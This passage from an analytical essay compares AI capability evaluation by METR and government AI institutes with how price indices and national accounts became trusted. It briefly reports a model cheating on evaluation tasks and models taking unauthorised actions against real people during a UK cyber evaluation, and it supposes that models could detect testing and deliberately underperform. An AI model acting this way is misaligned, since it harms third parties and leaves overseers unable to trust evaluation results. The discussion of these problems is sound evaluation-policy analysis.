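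*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines the claims people make from scores. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is good evidence that a model can solve problems on mathematics tests, but a claim that it can reason in general needs further evidence. This is the problem of construct validity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on all questions like them.

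The time horizon is better defined than most measures, because METR has written down what it means. But expressing it in hours suggests much more than that definition covers. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, and the human completion times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the tasks are too contrived, and the sample of people too small and biased, for the graph to show much about real jobs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50 percent success rate is no evidence of reliability, which most employers need.

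The usual reply is that trends can be informative even when levels are not. If METR's human testers were all too slow by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be unaffected. Fishery scientists use the same reasoning when they assume that a research ship always catches the same share of the fish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by recalculating METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR also relied on a trend in its November study of Anthropic, which reported that the company's scores on a broad benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to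 2.8.

This is a good reply when the errors stay constant, but there is reason to think some do not. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier models, so the way METR counts cheating now affects the trend as well as the level. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, that could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for AI models. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range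 between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from measuring task difficulty by human time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* offers a partial check from the company's records of its own research. It estimates that from March to October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on real tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Under METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, these figures give a 50 percent horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over 2 hours. Both horizons are well below the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but the growth implies doubling about every five months, not far from METR's trend.

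The same calculation at 80 percent success gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Two points are too few to fit a curve confidently, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. The required success rate can therefore change the trend too, and the defence of relative trends is weaker for jobs where failure is expensive.

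### Two measures against the four tests

The first of the four tests for a settled indicator is a written definition of what it measures. METR's time horizon meets this test fairly well, though the rule on cheating turned out to be part of the definition.

METR's measurement partly meets the second condition, a public method that others could repeat. METR publishes its raw results and code, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could redo the calculation. They could not test a new model themselves, because most of the tasks are secret. Statistical offices similarly do not tell the public which shops they visit. An outside body with access to the secret tasks could repeat the test without making them public.

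METR keeps a dated log of its changes and explained the March correction openly. But it decides for itself when to change the method and, unlike the BLS with its new price formula, does not have to publish a trial version first. It did worst on continued use. In June, it set its own indicator aside when it had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It concluded that the model had not, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

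CAISSI defines its estimate of the lag clearly enough, as the time since American models had the same fitted ability, and has published the formula. It had promised a fuller account of the method in May. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole calculation because some of the tasks are private.

The procedure for changes is the weakest part. In May the centre tested five fields. Its July results cover four, leaving out abstract reasoning, and include a new cyber benchmark. Each list is reasonable, but DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored only 46 percent on the abstract reasoning test, against 79 for GPT-5.5, so the July list might well have put it less than 8 months behind. A statistical office that changed its basket this way would normally recalculate the old figure on the new basis and publish both.

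## What government AI institutes and standards bodies have done

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing AI models in November 2023. A price collector can walk into any shop, but the strongest AI models run on a few companies' servers, so a tester needs the company's consent to examine one before release. Both institutes get that consent through voluntary agreements.

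### Two institutes and a network

UK AISI, part of the British government's technology department, tests leading models in fields that matter for national security and public safety, and studies how developers could make their systems safer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, drew on two years of these tests. In a review of its work in 2025, UK AISI described a new research partnership with Google DeepMind, including shared data and joint publications, and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their agreements with the government. The institute has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model. Most of the companies whose models it needs to test are American or American-owned, so a British minister would have little leverage if one of them stopped cooperating.

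The American centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also keeps the country's standards for physical measurement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new mandate in June 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security. It also assesses foreign models and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

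Those last duties are in tension with measurement. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy first among the centre's focus areas. The BLS, by contrast, has no duty to promote low prices while it measures them. The centre's estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones therefore deserve some extra scrutiny, although UK AISI, which has no such duty, found a similar lag on cyber tasks.

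Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the centre access to new models before release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the centre also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests both before and after release. The centre can test Chinese open-weight models at any time without the developer's cooperation. For its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, it downloaded Z.ai's model and ran it on cloud servers under its own control. It can test unreleased American models only while the companies cooperate.

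In one case, the centre's results may directly help decide what the government buys. Early in 2026 the centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the centre will support the evaluation of AI models during procurement under this agreement.

The third body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. A British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.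 The Network cannot bind its members, and they want different things from it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

China is not a member of the group writing guidance on how to measure AI models, although Chinese companies currently make some of the strongest open-weight models in the world. The national accounts had a similar split until communist governments fell, but a comparable political change is unlikely to end this one.

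### What the written guidance covers

On 30 January 2026 the American centre published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in which a computer grades the model's answers. It covers the process from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging. Comments closed on 31 March. The guide still seems to be a draft, since the Network's July guidance cites the January text and NIST's list of AI news from November includes no final version.

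NIST also said that it did not plan to publish the comments on its draft guide, whereas the UN Statistics Division reported on the comments it received about a chapter of the new national accounts standard. If the final guide differs from the draft, outsiders may find it hard to tell who asked for the change. The guide's intended readers include companies that develop models, and some of them presumably commented.

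In February the centre and another part of NIST published a second report, NIST AI 800-3, in which Keller and colleagues separate accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always gets the same 80 right. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80 percent, since it would give the same answers again. Its accuracy on similar questions is less certain, because the 100 questions are only a sample:

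- standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

If a model gets 80 of 100 benchmark questions right, its true accuracy on similar questions is probably between about 72 and 88 percent. Suppose a second model always gets 84 right, including 12 that the first model misses, but misses 8 that the first gets right. The second model is better on this benchmark. On similar questions, however, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the second model could easily be worse. An official choosing between them for real work needs to know how they compare on similar questions, but a table of benchmark scores usually shows only how they compare on the benchmark itself.

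Keller and colleagues tried their methods on 22 leading models and three public benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. That resembles Fithian's finding that the time a task takes people is an unreliable guide to its difficulty for AI. Models had the same average score, about 83 percent, on two other tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one with logical arguments. Their answers to the same question varied more on the logical arguments, so relying on a single answer there is riskier than the average suggests.

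The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. In it, the Network asks third-party evaluators, who test models they did not develop, to define the ability they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, explain why the tasks represent that ability, and discuss where they fall short. Wallach and colleagues had asked for something close to this.

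The most specific rule, on elicitation, is that evaluators should divide the questions into three sets. They look at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, adjust the prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the rest, and calculate the reported score only from the remaining 20 to 30 percent. The Network considers adjusting prompts and reporting scores on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

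Choosing the best of several prompts and reporting its score on the same questions can inflate the result. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly, whichever prompt the evaluator uses. On 25 questions, chance alone typically moves the score about 10 points in either direction. If the evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 25 questions and reports the best result, the expected score is about 65 percent. On new questions, the expected score would be 50 percent. CAISSI avoided this problem in its GLM-5.2 assessment by picking the most effective published attack against each model on one set of scenarios and then measuring how often it worked on another.

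The rule makes scores less precise because it leaves fewer questions in the final set. With 25 questions, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, too wide to separate most competing models. The Network concedes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

When evaluators compare models, the Network wants them always to grade answers the same way, but it allows different prompts and settings for different models if the aim is to see what each can do. Under this advice, both of ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra would be legitimate, and the evaluator would have to explain what each one measures. The advice is sensible, but it does not settle which score an official should use.

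The guide does not cover tests of AI agents, although the Network thinks that many of its practices apply to them. It also leaves out propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), the interpretation of results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the design of new tests. METR's time horizon and the exploit-writing and programming tasks that CAISI uses all test agents, so the guide does not settle how to count the runs in which a model cheats. It does warn that cheating happens, and suggests cutting off internet access and scanning the records of each run.

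The gap matters because developers increasingly deploy models as agents. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the members' main priority for further guidance.

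Leaving out interpretation is easier to defend. The manual for national accounts also gives no advice on slow growth, but it defines GDP, so countries that follow it are trying to measure the same quantity. The Network instead asks each evaluator to write a definition. Two evaluators could follow every step of the guide and publish scores for "cyber capability" that refer to different abilities, though their written definitions would make the difference easier to discover.

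The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of agreement and five open questions in February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists among the open questions what evaluators should keep secret and which tests they should put first when money is short. Three members have since written papers on these questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods, but withhold material that could help somebody build a weapon or that would contaminate later tests. France's recommends first asking which decision the results could change, then starting with cheap tests. Singapore's discusses how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. The Network has not adopted these papers as common rules.

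### Guidance with legal force

The European Union has gone further by linking validity to a law, much as it did when it turned the national accounts manual into a regulation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is true of the test itself and does not come from a fault in the method. It is externally valid if the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

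Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the Act's obligations, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The Code does not define capabilities or prescribe tests, so each company chooses how to measure its own model and then argues that the measurement was valid. This is a weaker system than the one for national accounts, in which Eurostat checks each country's figures against the same definitions.

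The formal standards bodies are working on AI more broadly. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have had a joint committee on AI, which includes China, since 2017. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organisation manages its use of AI. A technical specification from 2022 covers measuring how well a program sorts items into classes. Neither covers how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, mainly for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. They missed their original deadline of April 2025.

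A formal committee is slow, because national members have to comment and vote on each draft. It might still be the better place for definitions meant to last, while the Network's guides could change as quickly as the models do. CAISI's instructions to work for American "dominance" of international standards make this division of labour harder. Other countries would have reason to scrutinise a definition from a body with that aim.

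### Testing the same model together

In the 1920s and 1940s, the BLS and its rivals found that their indices mostly agreed when calculated by the same method. AI evaluators need similar comparisons using a common method, and the Network has run several.

At its first meeting, in November 2024, the Network reported a trial in which member institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The test covered general knowledge, several languages and whether the model invented facts about a text it had been given. Differences in method that seemed minor affected the results. The second exercise, published in 2025, tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, and its organisers concluded that AI graders still needed people to check them. A third, in the same year, tried out tests of agents, mainly to learn about the methods. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so institutes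 could easily share them. The results are less informative about closed models, which governments often find more worrying and which only some members can examine.

The British and American institutes have worked together more closely. They tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared while Moonshot was preparing to release the model's weights, so officials had some warning. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks.

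Joint work like this pools staff and tests, which helps when one partner has only $10 million a year. But it shows less about measurement error than two separate tests would. If the British and American teams each measured the same model with their own set-ups and published both figures, readers could see how much of a reported gap between two models might come from differences between the testers.

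As a partial substitute, CAISI compares its results with the developer's. In the GLM-5.2 assessment it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. The Network also recommends such checks, because a copy of a model run outside the developer can perform worse than the original if it is misconfigured. But an evaluator who investigates only the results that differ from the developer's will tend to end up with the developer's number. CAISI acknowledges in its full report that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI gave up in February, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks this is probably because of differences in the instructions, the surrounding software and the amount of text the model may generate. To its credit, CAISI published the lower scores anyway.

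### Who checks the testers

Mills's committee, Mitchell's committee and the Boskin Commission reviewed the price index, and outside experts review fish stock assessments at benchmark workshops. AI evaluators have had many critics, including the researchers who recalculated METR's time horizons, but these critics cannot make an evaluator change its method or answer their questions.

CAISI's chief of staff presented the centre's priorities to NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, in March 2026. The committee could ask why the centre chose its tests, but it advises on all of NIST's work, including atomic clocks and factory robots, so it is poorly suited to debating whether an ability score should weight five fields equally.

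Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own testing. There are some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The requirement does not include a direct check of the evaluators' methods, so its value depends heavily on how "qualified" comes to be interpreted.

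In the United States, OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives have promoted outside evaluation firms as a check on their companies, but the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. In September President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have if companies set up their own evaluation teams or hired outsiders.

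A small government centre could inspect AI evaluators much as Eurostat inspects national income figures, by examining their private tasks, repeating a few of their tests and publishing the faults it found. This would cost far less than testing every important model from scratch. The centre would need a right to see the evaluators' materials, because, as the Greek case showed, an inspector can do little without one.

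### Secret test data and shared software

In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a testbed designed to prevent contamination. An organisation can submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and NIST measures leading models on it. Developers can submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data, without seeing the data. NIST has tested companies' face recognition software in a similar way for more than twenty years, using photographs that the companies cannot see.

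The testbed is at an early stage. It opened with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. In an accompanying road map, NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tasks and a public leaderboard that gives each model's score with its margin of error, but the timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST tests models in the order they arrive. A NIST division separate from CAISSI runs the testbed, so the two could develop different practices, but a dispute over CAISSI may be less likely to disrupt the testbed. Because participation is voluntary, a company that expected a poor result could stay away.

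Shared software has spread faster. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. It sends questions to the model, handles errors, records what happened and grades the answers. CAISSI rebuilt a public benchmark for writing software exploits in Inspect and used an existing Inspect version of a science benchmark. The Network recommends Inspect or Moonshot, a program from Singapore, on the grounds that evaluators who write code from scratch make more mistakes and their work is harder to check.

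When two institutes use the same program, anyone comparing their results can rule out many differences in the code, though the settings can still differ. But if Inspect graded a certain kind of answer wrongly, every institute using it would make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Regnault's thermometers had the same problem. Outsiders can look for such faults because the code is public, but they cannot do so with METR's secret tasks.

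Evaluators also have to protect other people from the test. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute changed its evaluation protocols as a result. A tighter set-up can change what a model is able to do, so scores from before and after may not be strictly comparable. Evaluators could run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as the BLS does when it changes a formula, but only if the old version is safe to run.

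### Political control of the American centre

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models. They must also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to a letter from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, to two White House officials, the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

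A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as a pause while the government carried out the order. In a letter of 26 June, Budd asked the officials to let the centre keep publishing as far as possible. He argued that its work helped American researchers and warned businesses about flaws in Chinese models.

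The centre nevertheless published two assessments in July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 8 July as its completion date and 17 July as its release date. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed within days. The instruction may have covered only American models, since both reports were about Chinese ones and senior officials had reason to publicise those. The centre may instead have got an exception for each report, or the pause may never have been as complete as the Journal's sources thought. The first explanation fits best, but not perfectly, because the GLM-5.2 report also gave cyber scores for three of the strongest American models.

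The centre seems to have largely stopped publishing reports on models after July. In November its page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its latest news. By then it had issued guidance on how to prepare for incidents during AI training and testing, so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing research was a little too sweeping.

One argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could tell criminals which model to use and for what. Another is that classified test questions cannot leak into a company's training data. But an agency can hide the questions and still publish the definition, the method and the score, as METR largely does. Under the executive order, a secret measurement could decide how the government classifies a model, and only people with clearance could judge whether the measurement was good. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center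 for Justice, a legal research institute, also thinks treating safety as a matter of national security pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. A new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has doubled as acting director since then. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to suit the industry, though nobody has produced evidence that anyone altered a result.

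The BLS kept publishing to a calendar it announces well in advance, even after its commissioner was dismissed in 2025, so people would notice a missed release the same morning. CAISI publishes an assessment when it has one ready, so outsiders cannot tell a report that officials suppressed from one that the staff never wrote. A published schedule would be one of the easiest protections for CAISI to adopt, even if it covered only a few tests a year on the leading models.

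The table sets the institutes' work so far against four functions that helped to make older indicators usable.

| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written standards | NIST's draft guide and its report on statistics; the Network's first guide; validity requirements in the EU's Code of Practice | A final version of NIST's guide; common definitions of the abilities that evaluators measure; Network guidance on agents, propensity and interpretation |
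| Comparison between producers | The Network's exercises on shared models; joint British and American tests | Regular publication of separate results for the same leading model |
| Outside review | NIST's general advisory committee; independent evaluators under the EU's Code; public comment on NIST's draft | Guaranteed access for reviewers in the United States; publication of the comments that NIST receives |
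| Protected production | NIST's testbed with withheld data; private benchmarks; Inspect | A release calendar for CAISSI; protection against orders to stop publishing; a legal right to test unreleased models |

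## Does the comparison with AI evaluation hold

The case for expecting AI scores to become as usable as the price index rests on three premises:

1. Price indices, national accounts and fish stock assessments became settled because of institutions, such as outside review and written standards, and not because people simply got used to them.
2. Institutions of the same kind can work for measurements of AI capability.
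3. The government institutes and standards bodies now working on AI evaluation are doing that job.

The history mostly supports the claim about institutions. Such institutions can work for some AI measurements, but it is doubtful that they can for others, and the present institutes are doing only part of the job.

### Did institutions settle the older indicators?

All three cases are successes, which is a reason to doubt the comparison. Studying only successful indicators can show that they had review panels and written standards, but not whether failed indicators had them too. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) runs the same risk by drawing lessons for AI from cars, aircraft and medicines, all fields where testing is known to have worked. Part of its evidence is the car safety regulator's own estimate that car safety programmes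 saved 613,501 American lives between 1960 and 2012.

The official US poverty line shows that an indicator can have these institutions and still be disputed. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, devised it in the early 1960s by tripling the cost of a cheap but adequate diet, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since raised the line only in step with prices. The line has a written definition and a public method, and it helps decide who gets food assistance. A National Research Council panel recommended a replacement in 1995, and the Census Bureau has published a second measure since 2011, but the official line still follows Orshansky's method. Outside review can settle a measure only if somebody is able to act on it, and acting on it here would have changed who counted as poor.

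Argentina's price index is better evidence that institutions matter, because it wasn't chosen for its success and because the institution changed while the country and the indicator stayed the same. The index was decades old when a minister took control of it in 2007, but its age did not protect it. It recovered only when professional statisticians were back in charge.

A rival explanation is that indicators become settled when a lot of money depends on them. Wages depended on the American price index from July 1942, and an outside committee reported on it fifteen months later. EU budget contributions began to depend on national income in 1988, and the accounting rules became law in 1996. In both cases, the money created the demand for review and rules. But money also makes an indicator harder to correct, as happened with Britain's Retail Prices Index, so the best time to set up review is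 probably soon after people start to care about a number.

METR's time horizon is at about that stage. Few formal rules use it, but The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing to beat each other's scores and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is slowing.

The table compares how long agreement took.

| Indicator | Early dispute | Agreed procedure | Years |
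|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer price index | 1933: federal unions object to an outdated list of goods | 1945: unions and government agree on a narrower name after two outside reviews | 12 |
| National accounts | 1942: Kuznets and the Commerce Department differ over war spending | 1953: first international standard | 11 |
| Fish stock assessments | 1980s: scientists overestimate Canada's northern cod | 1998: US fisheries agency sets up a pool of outside reviewers | 9 to 18 |
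| AI capability | 2023: Britain and the United States announce testing institutes | None yet; first common guide in July 2026 | 3 so far |

Choosing these dates required some judgment. The fisheries row is the least exact, because the dispute and the procedure were in different countries. If the test for the price index is the first time the BLS changed its formula after publishing a trial version, the interval is 66 years. AI evaluators are not late by any of these counts.

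### Tests that run out or leak

AI capability differs from prices, output and fish in at least five ways that could stop similar institutions from working. The most obvious is that it changes faster. Committees take years to write a standard, but an AI test may be useful for only months. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and by May the suite was no longer hard enough for the newest models. Even a yearly review can be too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they updated the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, within a year of its first edition. Over that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 percent.

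Price statisticians also measure something that keeps changing. They can do this because their standards define the quantity being measured and the rules for revising the basket, while staff replace the goods in it. When they introduce a new basket, they price it alongside the old one for a month and join the two series with a single factor. If the old index stands at 150 when the new one starts at 100, they multiply every later figure in the new index by 1.5.

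METR had the data for such a join in January, since it tested some models on both its old and new suites. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, a factor of 0.42, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, a factor of 1.55, so no single factor fits both. The doubling time since 2023 also shortened, from 165 days to 131. Some of this is noise, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. Replacing tasks is therefore harder than replacing goods, but it is still possible if evaluators test a wide range of models on both suites before the old one runs out of hard enough tasks.

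Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may train on the answers. This difference is the easiest to handle, because an evaluator can keep only the tasks secret, as a statistical office does with its list of shops. Secrecy takes more work for AI, since the evaluator has to send the tasks to the model. According to METR's tracker, when METR tests an open-weight model, it has to find a hosting company that agrees not to keep the data.

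### Models and companies that do not cooperate

Unlike cod, which do not behave differently when a research ship catches them, a capable AI model might work out that it is being tested and hold back. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose.

Statisticians have long dealt with people who mislead them, such as the Greek ministries that hid their deficits and fishing fleets that report only part of their catch. Their main defence is a second source of data that the people reporting do not control. Scientists use surveys from research ships to check the fleets' reports, and prices collected from supermarket websites showed that Argentina's official index understated inflation. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to compare test results with records of how people use a model after its release. This would serve the same purpose, but so far the best such records belong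 to the developers.

A shop that reports a false price barely affects the American price index, because it is one of about 22,000, but a single model that deliberately underperforms invalidates the whole measurement. Also, leaving aside cheating and leaked answers, a test can only underestimate what a model can do. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe. Officials could reasonably use scores to require more safeguards, but they should be more cautious about using them to waive safeguards.

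The most serious difference is that AI evaluators depend on voluntary access, because better methods can't fix that. No foreign government could keep British price collectors out of British shops. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September the White House reportedly asked leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

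Access can also come with conditions on what the tester publishes. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in the company's AI progress came from its use of its own AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, including most of the evidence METR found convincing. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the calculation, though the figure may well be right. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

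Proposals for government measurement of AI differ on how much access to demand. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments track AI much as they track inflation, with officials testing commercially available systems and seeing no more than an ordinary customer would. (Clark already worked at Anthropic.) This would need no cooperation from companies and would cover released and open-weight models, but not the unreleased models that now worry governments most. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware, and giving legal protection to employees who speak out as Argentina's statisticians did.

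Inspectors have usually gained such powers after a scandal, as Eurostat did after Greece misreported its deficit. A similar path for AI would mean waiting for a developer to mislead a testing institute about something important.

### Dangers that have not happened yet

When a developer or evaluator concludes that a model is below a danger threshold, it is predicting, for instance, that nobody could use the model to build a particular weapon. If no attack follows, the prediction may have been right, or perhaps nobody tried. Weidinger and colleagues point out that car and drug regulators get much more feedback. After COVID-19 vaccination began, a US database of adverse events helped reveal that some people, mainly young men and teenage boys, developed inflammation of the heart muscle, and regulators then added a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage. AI has no such routine. According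 to UK AISI, members of the international network of AI institutes have not agreed even on whether evaluations should start from a theory of how an ability leads to harm. Without such a theory, it is hard to know which later events would count against a score.

Fishery scientists have a partial answer in their retrospective checks, which compare old estimates with newer ones. AI evaluators could run similar checks by testing old models again with better methods, and METR's January tables allow a small trial. They give old and new horizons for five models released in 2025:

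| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | −7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | −22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | −15% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | −36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | −10% |

The average gap, calculated like Mohn's rho, is −0.18. That is just outside the range in which fishery scientists would leave the assessment of a fairly long-lived stock unadjusted. Five models are too few for much confidence, and METR's March correction then lowered recent horizons. But the exercise takes almost no work, and underestimating capability is the dangerous kind of error.

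Checks like this test whether a score is stable, but not whether a threshold is in the right place. Testing the threshold may require real incidents. Some have already happened, including unauthorised actions by models against real people during a British cyber evaluation. An institute could compare each incident with the scores it had previously given the model involved, and publish the result.

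Institutions like those behind the older indicators can plausibly work for comparing models that anyone can buy or download, and for tracking trends over time. They are much less likely to work for showing that an unreleased model is safe, at least while companies decide what the testers see.

### What the present institutes are doing

The institutes have begun to write common standards and compare results on the same models. They have made far less progress on outside review and protection against political interference, which mattered most in the older cases when a number became unwelcome.

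The institutes are only three years old, as the table of dates shows, which is a good reason for not yet having settled standards but a weaker one for not having outside review. A panel of outside statisticians could review CAISSI's ability scores in less than the fifteen months that the price index had to wait for its review in wartime, and would need only a modest budget and access to the private tasks.

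Private bodies fill some of the gap. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments did not measure AI, companies would probably pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. That has been only partly true. METR, which has about 30 staff, gets its money mainly from philanthropists, though AI companies give it free computing credits. It is still a poor substitute for a statistical office. The companies could withdraw the credits, and METR warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. A copy from the summer listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no figure.

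Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should help set requirements for private testing firms, and that Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms. That would be the first regular check on the testers. Many of those firms would probably use UK AISI's software, Inspect, so the institute would need to avoid approving its own methods.

### A benchmark workshop for the time horizon

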